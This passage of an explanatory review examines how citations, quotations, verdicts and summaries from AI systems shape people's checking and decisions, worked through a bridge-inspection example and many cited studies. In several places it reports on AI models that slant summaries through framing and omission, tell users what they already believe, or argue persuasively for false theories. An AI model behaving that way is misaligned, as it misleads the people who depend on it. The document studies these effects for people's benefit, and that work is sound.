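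Worledge and colleagues used 480 questions to test answers ranging from extracts to free synthesis. People rated answers closer to free synthesis up to 200% more useful, but the share of fully supported sentences fell by as much as half. Paraphrased sentences took people over 40% longer to check than quotations, and some free syntheses took three times as long.

Entailed summaries were more useful than quotations, often because they could include a reasoning step that quotations can't. One question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quotations gave facts about each film and director and left the reader to compare them, while the entailed summary gave the answer, which was no. For a question like this, a good design might show the summary with the quotations underneath.

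Developers can avoid some of the trade-off. Google's Gemini, tested in 2024, was about as useful as the entailed summaries, but its citations fully supported only 15.0% of its sentences. The researchers' own systems selected quotations first and then wrote from them, and 95% to 100% of their citations supported at least part of the sentence they were attached to, even in free syntheses. These systems are old, so the exact figures are out of date, but choosing the evidence before writing still seems sensible.

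### Making citations quicker to check

Software can check that quotations are exact. The system keeps a copy of each source it retrieves, and the AI puts quoted words in quotation marks in its answer. An ordinary program then searches the copies for each quotation and flags or removes any that it can't find. Worledge and colleagues used this kind of matching to attach citations to quotations. Because the program only compares wording, it catches an inexact quotation even when the quotation sounds right.

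An exact quotation can still mislead. If the inspectors wrote that they found "no rust on the bearings we could reach", a program would accept "no rust on the bearings" as an exact match. The reader needs to see the rest of the sentence, so the citation should lead to the passage and not just to a 60-page report. Some links in Google's AI Overviews include a piece of the cited text, which lets a browser jump to the passage and highlight it.

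Designers could also show the supporting sentence when the reader hovers over a citation. Students in Ouyang and Narechania's study hovered more often than they clicked, so this preview might reach people who would never open the page. *To Believe or Not To Believe* found that retrieved passages can speed up checking.

A second AI model could check whether each source supports its sentence before the reader sees the answer. The checker used by Xu and colleagues agreed with people on 98 of 100 claims, and the one used by Agnoli and colleagues agreed on 81 of 100 statements. In 16 of those 19 disagreements, the checker rejected a statement that people considered supported. Such a tool could direct readers to the most doubtful sentences, but it is also an AI that can make mistakes, and it compares the sentence only with the source. If the inspector overlooked a rusty bearing, the engineer could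 read the quotation, follow the link and see the checker's approval, and still make the same mistake.

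## Showing evidence or giving a verdict

Citations and quotations usually come attached to an answer that the AI has already given. A system could instead show its material and leave the answer to the reader. An evidence display shows source material or measurements without saying what to conclude. A verdict is the AI's own conclusion or recommendation. The engineer's report could take either form:

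| Verdict | Evidence display |
|---|---|
| Leave the bridge open. The chance of a dangerous fault is 10%. One strain reading is high, but the photographs show no crack. | Tonight's reading from strain gauge 7, which is above its range for the past year. Readings from the other 23 gauges, all within their ranges. The three latest photographs of the joint beside gauge 7. |

The verdict takes the engineer seconds to read and draws on what the system has learned from other bridges. Few people could turn a strain reading into a probability on their own. If the system's conclusions are usually better than the engineer's, the engineer will make fewer mistakes by adopting them.

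But a system can find the right material and draw the wrong conclusion from it. An engineer who looks at the photographs may notice that they are too blurred to show a crack, which she couldn't learn from a verdict that no crack is visible. Unlike the 10% estimate, the advice to leave the bridge open also depends on how the developers weighed the two possible mistakes, and the engineer can't see that weighting.

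### When the AI is unsure

Researchers at Google DeepMind compared many versions of the two approaches in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). They used 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out exact quotations, explained what these implied about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the majority verdict and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority.

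The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, while people recruited online were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time.

Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, then rated sentences on which the AI had low confidence. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. In the paper's example, about whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, the evidence is a set of search results and quotations. One quotation gives the amount in 100 grams, and another gives an adult's daily requirement. Other versions added the AI's reasoning, its verdict, its confidence or a combination of these.

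On the 280 hardest sentences, only search results with quoted evidence raised accuracy significantly. Explanations with verdicts helped most when the AI was right and did most harm when it was wrong:

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
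| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%. The difference between 64.0% and 61.5% could easily be due to chance, so when the AI was wrong, the quotations did no detectable harm but may not have helped either. One likely reason is that a search can find sound material even when the AI misreads it.

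The quotations seem to have helped more than the search itself. People who saw search results without selected quotations were right 68.7% of the time, barely more than those with no help. Another group saw two full AI outputs supporting opposite verdicts. This did not make them over-rely on the AI, but they had the lowest accuracy (64.9%), perhaps because they had so much to read.

Adding a confidence figure to a verdict didn't protect people from the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its verdict and confidence did significantly worse than people with no help, while people who saw only the verdict did not. The figures were fairly well calibrated, and they were all low for the sentences the AI got wrong. Perhaps a precise number makes a verdict look more carefully considered, even when the number is low.

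The advantage of quotations was not very robust. When the researchers repeated three of the versions with a bonus that doubled people's hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy, the quotation group's lead over the group with no help shrank from 6 points to 3.5 and was no longer statistically significant. Every kind of help also made people slower.

### Sending people only the hard cases

People don't have to rate every sentence. In a method called routing, Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and used people's majority vote for the other 280 of the 1,918 sentences. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, from 87.7% for the AI alone. When the people also saw search results and quotations, accuracy reached 91.3%. Only about 15% of the sentences went to people, which limited the possible gain, but routing with this evidence still produced nearly 30%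 fewer errors than the AI alone.

These figures may be somewhat too high. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the improvement. They also let people from earlier rounds take part in the round that produced the 91.3%, so practice may explain some of the gain.

People did better with practice. In a later round, unaided people judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 hard ones, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and seeing everything, including the verdict and the confidence figure, lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. Routing with unaided people was 90.3% accurate, which was still better than the AI alone. An organisation that chooses a display by testing it on new staff should therefore test it again once they know the work.

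### Passages, explanations and missed errors

Explanations can also change which mistakes people make without much changing how many. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues at the Australian research agency CSIRO asked 162 people to judge 15 AI answers about three articles on threatened animals. The researchers had replaced about 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer's wording, and the third saw an AI's explanation of the answer.

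| | Full article | Retrieved passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Average time for a right judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 30 | about 8 | about 6 | about 18 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 70 | about 6 | about 11 | about 1 |

The last two rows are calculated from the first two, assuming exactly 30 in every 100 answers were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the groups made very different mistakes. People with explanations rejected almost no right answers and accepted more than half of the wrong ones. People with passages were, if anything, too suspicious, probably because the three passages sometimes lacked the information they needed.

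Whether this matters depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose the 100 answers were reports that bridges are sound, with the engineer's losses of 100 units for leaving a faulty bridge open and 20 for closing a sound one. The total losses would be about 800 units with passages, 900 with the full article and 1,800 with explanations, the fastest aid.

People didn't rate the explanations as more trustworthy than the passages or the article. But those who saw explanations trusted the AI that had produced the original answers more. They rated their trust in it at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for people with passages and 4.1 for people with the article. They may have agreed with more answers and concluded that the AI was good.

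The effect also depended on the kind of answer. For simple answers, such as where a study took place, all three groups were about equally accurate. Other answers, such as a list of threats to the animal or a summary of the main finding, combined information from several parts of the article. On these, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with an explanation. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance. Irons and colleagues describe this comparison as exploratory, but it makes sense that three paragraphs are often too little to check a summary of a whole article.

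The explanations were a hard test for the participants. The researchers told them that the explanations came from a different AI that would check the answer, but had prompted that AI to justify every answer, right or wrong. It sometimes pointed out an error anyway. More neutral explanations might have done less harm.

### When everyone can open the evidence

Explanations don't always increase over-reliance. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on eight claims taken from fact-checking websites. The AI was wrong about half of them. Everyone saw its verdict and a certainty figure, and could open two evidence documents on the same page. One group got nothing more, a second also got an explanation of the verdict, and a third got an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. For each claim, people chose to use the AI's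 verdict or do more research.

People without an explanation used 35.5% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 39.5% for those who read an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% for those who read about the AI's uncertainty. These differences were not significant. But explanations seemed to replace some reading, since 83% of people without one opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of people who had one.

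Even so, most people used the evidence. They said it had informed 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information, and only three of the 208 never opened a document. They checked much more than people did in the experiments with chatbot citations, who rarely even hovered over a link. Warren and colleagues suggest that having the documents on the same page helped, and that fact-checking may have felt more serious than ordinary questions.

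Sun's thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which includes a later version of this study, adds that people relied less on the AI's advice when they used the evidence. The evidence may have made them more careful, or people who already had doubts may have chosen to look at it.

Everyone saw a verdict, so the study doesn't show that verdicts are harmless. Even the group without explanations saw a verdict and a confidence figure, which were enough to cause over-reliance in the DeepMind study. The result does suggest that an explanation does less harm when people can compare it with its source, which the explanation group in the CSIRO study couldn't do. But being able to compare them can't be the only thing that matters, since people in the DeepMind study had the quotations next to the AI's reasoning and still made errors by following it.

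People can also open the evidence and still judge it poorly. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics in a document as a sign that it was credible.

### Evidence for and against each option

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against each option a person is considering and usually makes no recommendation. Miller compares two friends, Bluster and Prudence, who both have excellent judgement. Bluster always announces an answer and then defends it, which is also how most AI systems that explain their advice behave. Prudence asks what you plan to do, tells you the reasons for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest.

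In Miller's example, a doctor is choosing among seven possible diagnoses for a mark on a patient's skin. The system narrows these to three, and the doctor asks about one of them, basal cell carcinoma. The system lists the mark's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for this diagnosis, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can then ask about the other two.

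The argument for this design is that it suits how experts think. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who quickly reached a view and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. A system that gives reasons only for its own recommendation is little help to someone looking for evidence against it.

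Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system by giving each piece of evidence a weight:

weight = log [ P(evidence if the option is true) ÷ P(evidence if it is false) ]

A positive weight supports the option, and a negative weight counts against it. If the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the option is true, we can add their weights, which is the same as multiplying the ratios.

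The bridge system could have reached its 10% in this way. Suppose one bridge has a dangerous fault for every 18 sound ones, so the odds of a fault start at 1/18. A strain reading as high as tonight's occurs on 30% of faulty bridges and 5% of sound ones, which multiplies the odds by 6. Photographs show no crack on 30% of faulty bridges and 90% of sound ones, which multiplies the odds by 1/3. The odds are then 1/18 × 6 × 1/3 = 1/9, or a 10% chance of a fault.

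An engineer who sees that tonight's photographs are too blurred to show a crack can ignore the second ratio. The odds then rise to 6/18, or a 25% chance, which is above the threshold of 1/6, so the bridge should close. Someone who had only the 10% figure could not make this correction. Le and colleagues allow for such corrections in their formula by scaling each feature's weight according to how important the person thinks it is, down to zero if it is irrelevant.

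Le and colleagues tested the approach with 302 people, who judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence about that price. The other saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no recommendation. When the AI was wrong, the second group chose the same price as the AI 53% of the time, compared with 74% for the first. When the AI was right, the second group chose a different price slightly more often (24%, compared with 18%). The second group's stated probabilities were more accurate overall, with a Brier score of 0.267 compared with 0.290, and the two groups took about the same time.

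A third group saw the evidence about the price the AI had chosen, but wasn't told which price that was. They disagreed with the AI 41% of the time when it was right, and many ignored the evidence because they couldn't tell what it was evidence for. So an explanation that leaves out the verdict still needs to show which option each piece of evidence bears on.

Withholding an AI's recommendation looks good when the AI is wrong half the time. People can also follow misleading evidence as readily as a wrong verdict. For one house, the evidence clearly pointed to a medium price and every participant chose medium, but the actual price was high. A one-sided selection of true evidence, which the next section discusses, could mislead people in the same way.

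In a newer, less encouraging test, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people decided whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. The AI was right 70% of the time. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate than the other groups, including people with no AI. They also took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

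The groups did differ in how much evidence they wanted before saying that a theme was present. People who saw recommendations needed less than people without AI, while those who only explored the evidence needed about as much as people without AI. Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias because accuracy scores don't reveal it. It isn't clearly a fault in this task, since people without AI were already very reluctant to say yes. But the engineer's threshold should depend on how harmful each of the two mistakes would be, and a recommendation that moved it could do damage even if the engineer was right just as often.

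Evaluative AI also requires more effort from people. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that they may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier. Miller admits that people who ignore recommendations and explanations might ignore evidence too. He suggests using evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions where someone is accountable and has time to explore.

### Does withholding a verdict waste the AI's accuracy?

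Hiding an AI's verdict is sometimes wasteful when the AI is right more often than the person using it. When people in the DeepMind study rated all the sentences, even the people who had AI help were less accurate than the AI alone.

But showing people a good verdict also loses some of its accuracy, because they sometimes overrule it. If the rates from the 280 hard sentences stayed the same however often the AI was right, people with quotations would be more accurate than people with the AI's reasoning and verdict as long as the AI was right less than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, the AI alone would be more accurate than either group. Showing people the reasoning and verdict would be the best choice only between those two figures. These cut-offs are rough, since the rates would surely change on easier sentences, but they suggest that a verdict good enough to be worth showing is often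 good enough to use without asking a person to rate the case again.

Routing therefore answers much of the objection. The AI can decide the cases where its verdicts are reliable, and people can decide the rest by looking at evidence. This works only if the AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and an earlier section showed that some models' confidence does not. Routing also doesn't help when a person has to make every decision, for example because the law requires it.

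A system could show the evidence first and give its verdict after the person has recorded a view. Le and colleagues cite research in which this order reduced over-reliance. They also cite studies in which radiologists who decided first made less use of the AI's advice, even though it was more accurate than they were. Miller objects that such a system is still what he calls Bluster, because it only delays its verdict.

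Miller accepts that recommendations may work best for large numbers of routine decisions. They may also be necessary when there is no time to weigh evidence. A later section compares two kinds of aircraft display, those that show pilots a problem and those that tell them what to do.

The engineer has a few hours to decide about one bridge, and the 10% estimate is close enough to the threshold that one blurred photograph can change the decision. It would make sense for the system to show the strain reading and the photographs first, then the estimate and how much each piece of evidence contributed to it, without advising whether to close the bridge.

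## How true and checkable facts can still mislead

A strain reading and some photographs help the engineer only if they fairly represent the bridge's condition. She can confirm that the reading is accurate and the photographs are genuine without learning what the system left out.

Suppose strain gauge 7, beside the main joint, is above its normal range tonight, and the other 23 gauges are within theirs. Each of these reports makes the bridge seem safer than it is:

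| Problem | Report | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | All 24 gauges are within their normal ranges. | Gauge 7 is not. |
| Omission | Twenty-three gauges are within their normal ranges. | It leaves out the twenty-fourth. |
| Framing | Reassuringly, 23 of the 24 gauges are normal, and just one is a little high. | The facts are all there, but the wording plays down a high reading beside the main joint. |
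| Design of the test | The crack-detection software found no cracks. | Its developers set it to report only cracks wider than 5 mm. |

An engineer who looks up every statement will find only one that is false. Costello and colleagues distinguish an argument's local truth (whether each claim in it is true) from its global truth (whether its conclusion is true). In their experiments on conspiracy theories, the AI's arguments for a theory raised people's belief in it by 5 to 12 points even in the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate.

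Sticking to the truth did restrict the AI somewhat. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, it failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, often because it ended up arguing against it while presenting the facts. Those conversations lowered belief in the theory by 14 points on average.

### Omission and framing by language models

Models can slant a summary while keeping almost all the facts. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, tested 12 model set-ups on 160 invented scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a choice and three against it. Each set-up summarised the facts twice, once with neutral instructions and once in a role with a goal, such as a health-plan specialist trying to enrol more families in a programme.

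The goal hardly affected which facts the models included. Unfavourable facts appeared 99.6% of the time with neutral instructions and 98.5% with a goal. But all 12 set-ups used more favourable wording when given a goal, and all 12 tended to move the favourable facts earlier, though in one set-up that shift could be due to chance. In one example, an $8,900 limit on a family's yearly costs became "just $8,900", and a rule that the plan covered outside providers only in listed emergencies became an "emergency safety net".

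The slant was often mild. Two people compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair was goal-driven. They judged the goal-driven summary more favourable than the evidence warranted 56% of the time in the 25 pairs that the researchers' measure scored as most distorted, and 14% of the time in the 25 least distorted pairs.

The effect also depends on the subject. Giannouris and colleagues found almost no slant in legal scenarios for most models. But *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) found that AI legal summaries included different content, and seemed to favour different sides, depending on the model's role.

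A summary can change a decision even if nobody gives the model a goal. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a model cut 300 sections of US companies' quarterly reports to about 4% of their length. Two other AI models then judged whether each company's prospects looked good, neutral or bad. Their judgement changed in 31.5% of cases when they read the summary instead of the original, compared with 7.0% when they read the original again.

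The summaries tended to keep headline results and drop the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret them. This context made up 25% of the facts in the originals but only 9% in the summaries. Putting it back restored the original judgement in 37% of the cases where the judgement had changed, while adding the same number of other facts did so in 16% to 19%. So the missing context seems to explain some of the changes, but probably not most. The study tested AI models as readers, so people might react differently.

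Some evidence suggests that people's decisions change too. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa et al., 2025) reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of a review than after reading the review itself. The models in the study changed the sentiment of the source text in 26% of cases, for example from neutral to positive.

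People also select and frame facts when they write summaries. But *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared 27 models' news summaries with human-written ones and found that the models' summaries often contained more framing, with higher rates in science and public health.

Readers may not notice which way a summary leans. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found no significant difference in trust between people shown a summary that stressed harms and people shown one that stressed benefits.

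### A test designed to persuade

A source can also mislead by choosing which test to run, even if it reports every result honestly and the listener knows how the test works. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides whom to question and which forensic tests to order, and must report the full outcome. The investigation that gets him the most convictions incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

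The same thing can happen with bridges. Suppose ten of 100 bridges have a dangerous fault, and a repair company that profits from closures designs the test. The engineer closes a bridge if the chance of a fault reaches 1/6. With no test, she leaves all 100 open, because 10% is below 1/6. A perfect test would lead her to close ten. The company wants more closures than that, so it sets the test to flag all the faulty bridges and a share x of the sound ones. It makes x as large as it can while a flag still justifies closing the bridge:

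0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9x) = 1/6, so x = 5/9

The test therefore flags ten faulty bridges and 50 sound ones. At exactly 1/6, closing a flagged bridge and leaving it open have the same expected cost, and the model assumes that the engineer then does what the company prefers. (If she didn't, the company could flag 49 sound bridges instead of 50.)

| | Bridges closed | Mistakes | Loss over 100 bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
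| No test | 0 | 10 faulty bridges left open | 1,000 units |
| The company's test | 60 | 50 sound bridges closed | 1,000 units |
| Perfect test | 10 | None | 0 units |

Nobody lies to the engineer and she reasons correctly, but she closes 60% of the bridges when only 10% are faulty. Her expected loss is 10 units per bridge, the same as if she had no report.

The company can't make her more suspicious on average. Her estimates after the test must average out to the 10% she started with, as they do with 60% of bridges at 1/6 and 40% at zero. But the company can choose how to spread her suspicion across the bridges. It loses nothing by clearing 40 bridges, because she would have left them open anyway, and clearing them lets the test raise the other 60 just to the threshold. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that persuasion like this works whenever the listener would not already do what the source wants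 and a slight change in her beliefs would not change her decision. A company that wanted bridges to stay open would not need a test, because the engineer would leave them all open without any useful information.

The company's test can still help her choose which bridges to inspect. Suppose a perfect inspection costs 12 units. It is worth only 10 units on a bridge she knows nothing about, but about 16.7 on a flagged one, so she should inspect the 60 flagged bridges before closing any. The company's plan works only if she has to act on the flag alone.

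She would be worse off if she didn't know how the test worked. If she thought it flagged only 10% of sound bridges, she would take a flag to mean a 53% chance of a fault. The company could then flag every bridge, and she would close them all, at a loss of 18 units each, until she became suspicious. AI users face a similar risk because they seldom know how a developer chose the cut-off for an alarm.

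### When silence is informative

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that if a source can withhold evidence but can't fake it, a sceptical listener may still be able to learn everything the source knows.

Suppose an inspection can put the chance of a fault at 2%, 6%, 10%, 14% or 18%, each equally likely. The contractor who maintains the bridge knows the result and may keep it secret. The contractor's fee falls as the engineer's estimate of the chance of a fault rises.

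1. If contractors never revealed anything, the engineer would assume the average, 10%. A contractor with a result of 2% or 6% would do better by revealing it.
2. Silence would then mean 10%, 14% or 18%, which average 14%, so a contractor with 10% would reveal it too.
3. Silence would now mean 14% or 18%, which average 16%, so a contractor with 14% would also speak up.
4. Only contractors with 18% would have a reason to stay silent, so the engineer would know what silence meant.

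Economists call this unravelling. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) reviews the theory for markets, where sellers choose which verifiable information to give buyers.

Unravelling can fail when the decision is yes or no. If the contractor cares only about keeping the bridge open, he can withhold all five results. The engineer's estimate then stays at 10%, and she leaves the bridge open even when the true figure is 18%. She can prevent this by assuming the worst and closing any bridge that comes without an inspection result.

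The argument depends on several assumptions, and most of them look doubtful when an AI summarises records that the engineer has never seen:

- **She can verify what the source reveals.** This one may hold, since a quotation with a link lets her check the passage.
- **She knows what the source could have revealed.** This usually fails. If the AI's report contains nothing about the bearings, there may be no bearing inspection on file, or the AI may have missed it or left it out.
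- **Revealing more costs nothing.** A one-page summary of ten years of records has to leave out nearly everything, so most omissions are innocent. If she treated each one as bad news, she would close every bridge.
- **She knows what the source wants.** People seldom see the instructions a company has given its chatbot.
- **She treats silence as a warning.** People often do the opposite. The students in Skitka's flight simulation missed events because the aid had not announced them.

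### When the AI follows the user's guess

An AI may select evidence that fits the user's own view, even when it has no fixed conclusion to promote. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analysed this mathematically. Suppose a person forms a guess from some early evidence and tells a chatbot, which replies with examples that the guess would predict. If she takes them for a fair sample of the world, she will become more confident in her guess. But the examples depend on her guess rather than on what is true, so across many such people, confidence rises while the share who hold each belief stays the same on average, and the group gets no closer to the truth. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a similar problem, in which a chatbot picks whatever reply most strengthens the user's stated belief,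 whether or not it is true.

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction with 557 people and a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess, saw another sequence from GPT-5.1, and revised their guess. In three of the five groups, the researchers controlled how the AI chose its sequences, but every sequence had to obey the true rule. If someone guessed "increases by 2", the AI might show 8-10-12 to support the guess or 2-8-14 to contradict it.

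| How the AI chose its sequences | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The researchers told a fifth group's AI to be agreeable and support people's guesses, and that group found the rule 11.8% of the time. People who used GPT-5.1 with no special instructions did about as badly. The puzzle was abstract and nothing depended on the answer, so the effect might be weaker or stronger for beliefs people care about.

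Random examples may have worked better than contrary ones because they could rule out several ideas at once. The sequence 2-8-14 rules out "increasing by 2", but it still fits "increasing even numbers" and "equal steps". Someone who saw 10-4-8 would have to abandon all three ideas.

### Remedies for selection

A fixed template makes an AI report cover the same items in the same order every time. A bridge report might list every gauge, joint and bearing, and allow "not examined" as an entry. The engineer would then know what the report could have included and could investigate any blank. US guidance on medical software, covered in a later section, also addresses the omission of material information.

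But a template can't list a fault nobody thought of, or stop an AI from describing a high reading as "just" a little high. Requiring equal coverage can also have side effects. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Alessa and colleagues, tested summaries that gave equal space to the beginning, middle and end of a product review. With one small model, the summaries matched the reviews more closely overall, but the share that leaned towards the beginning rose from 7% to 15%.

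Instructions can reduce slanted wording. When Giannouris and colleagues told two small models to cover every fact without softening or amplifying any, the shift in wording fell by nearly two-thirds. This helps only if the organisation writing the instructions wants a balanced summary.

A report can also state which records the AI searched, what it searched for, how many it found and why it left some out. The number of attempts matters too. If a test wrongly flags a sound bridge 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, ten tests of a sound bridge will produce at least one flag 65% of the time. "The test flagged this bridge" would then be true but very weak evidence of a fault. Having ordinary software log the searches is safer than asking the AI what it did, because the AI's answer could be wrong.

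Knowing how a test works protects the engineer from misreading the result, but it doesn't make the result useful. She knew exactly how the repair company's test worked and still lost as much as she would have without the test. She would do better to have a say in the test before anyone runs it, for example by choosing the cut-off.

One easy remedy is to ask the AI for contrary evidence. This seemed to help in the number puzzle, where 14.1% of people found the rule with contrary examples and 5.9% with ordinary GPT-5.1, though the difference was only just statistically significant. Asking for caveats can also help. When Lee and colleagues told the summarising model to keep the context needed to interpret each point, the share of changed judgements on the quarterly reports fell from 31.5% to 21.2%. But an AI that searches thoroughly enough will find something worrying about almost any bridge,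 so the engineer also needs to know how thoroughly it searched.

The most direct remedy is to have someone else choose the evidence. Adding a second reader who sees only the same selection is not enough. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), AI agents read true social media posts that suggested a rumour without establishing it. In one case, an agent assumed that a count of 13 people was the number of hostages in a siege. The agents accepted most of the rumours, and acceptance stayed above 50% when the researchers took a majority vote or had another AI review the same posts.

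Lee and colleagues found that checking summaries against the original records helped only slightly more than asking a single model to keep the context. Two models each wrote summaries, and an AI agent checked their disagreements against the records and picked the better-supported version. This cut the share of changed judgements to 19.5%.

The engineer could also pick some of the evidence at random. Suppose 15 of the 300 photographs show rust and the AI has shown her none of them. If she opens 20 at random, she has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one. But if a crack appears in only one photograph, her chance of finding it is under 7%. A random sample is a good way to expose a slanted selection, but it will usually miss a single important item. To find the crack, she needs someone who knows where cracks start.

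That person could be someone who wants the opposite outcome. If a contractor who wants the bridge open has left out a bad reading, a safety officer who wants it closed has a strong reason to look for it. Both need access to the full records. But neither will mention a fact that hurts them both, so the engineer might never hear about a missed inspection that would get them both in trouble.

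## Deciding well when time is short

The engineer has to decide about the bridge tonight, and a contractor and a safety officer would need time to search the full records. She would also have to read what they found before she knew whether to ignore it, and traffic would keep crossing the bridge while she read. In theory, if getting and reading the information took no time, it couldn't make her decision worse on average, because she could ignore it.

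Extra material also makes the important items harder to find. Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, cite experiments in which people worked more slowly when they had more information, and faster when someone filtered out what was irrelevant. In another experiment, people in distracting surroundings could reason about no more than two ideas at once. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the most forceful AI explanations made people much slower, even without counting the time the text took to appear. Explanations changed how often people relied on the AI's predictions but not how accurate their decisions were.

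### An engine problem on the space shuttle

Horvitz and Barry designed displays for the flight engineers at NASA's Mission Control who monitored the space shuttle's engines. If something went wrong while an engine was firing, an engineer had to decide whether to continue the burn, stop it, or redirect fuel to other engines. Continuing could destroy the engine or the shuttle. Stopping before the shuttle reached its target speed could force the crew to ditch in the ocean or cause them to miss their chance to re-enter the atmosphere. Hesitating was also dangerous, because a burn that continued during a propellant failure could cause an explosion.

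The old display put figures for two large engines and three banks of small thrusters on one crowded screen. Trends in the readings can reveal that a sensor has failed and the engine is fine, but engineers had to request separate screens to see them. The displays could be a burden when a decision was urgent, especially for trainees.

A new system called Vista went into service in 1993. It calculated the probability of each fault from the shuttle's data. When the chance of a problem passed a small threshold, it listed the most likely faults and ranked the possible actions. It could also expand the panel for the affected engine while keeping every panel in its usual place, so engineers knew where to look. They could still open any other data manually.

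### The value of revealing an item

Horvitz and Barry also wanted a general rule for choosing what to show. They proposed the expected value of revealed information, which is the gain from the better action that an extra item brings about. The system works out which action an expert would choose from the current display, and which one the same expert would choose after also seeing the item. It then uses all the data it has to estimate how well each action would turn out:

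value of revealing an item = expected result with the item − expected result without it

If the item would not change the action, its value is zero.

Suppose the engineer's display shows a 10% chance of a dangerous fault, so she keeps the bridge open. The system also has a strain trend that it hasn't shown her, which raises the chance to 40%. At 40%, the expected loss is 40 units if she keeps the bridge open and 0.6 × 20 = 12 units if she closes it. Showing her the trend would lead her to close the bridge, reducing the expected loss by 28 units.

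The engineer couldn't do this calculation because she hasn't seen the trend. Suppose she knows only that the trend raises the chance to 40% on one night in five and lowers it to 2.5% on the other four. She would keep the bridge open at 2.5% anyway, so the trend would change her decision only on the one night in five. Before looking, she should therefore value it at 0.2 × 28 = 5.6 units. If the delay from reading it would lose her 10 units, she should skip it. The computer already has the trend, so it can calculate that tonight the trend is worth much more than 10 units.

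The net value takes the delay into account. If reading the trend costs 10 units, showing it gains 18. If reading it costs 30, showing it loses 2, so the display should leave it out. (Horvitz and Barry's full formula recalculates each outcome for the later time, because a delay can also change which action is best.)

The calculation favors hiding a trend that should make her close the bridge because it only compares showing the trend with not showing it. The system could also recommend closing the bridge, which she could read in seconds. When evidence takes too long to read, a recommendation may be the only useful thing to show.

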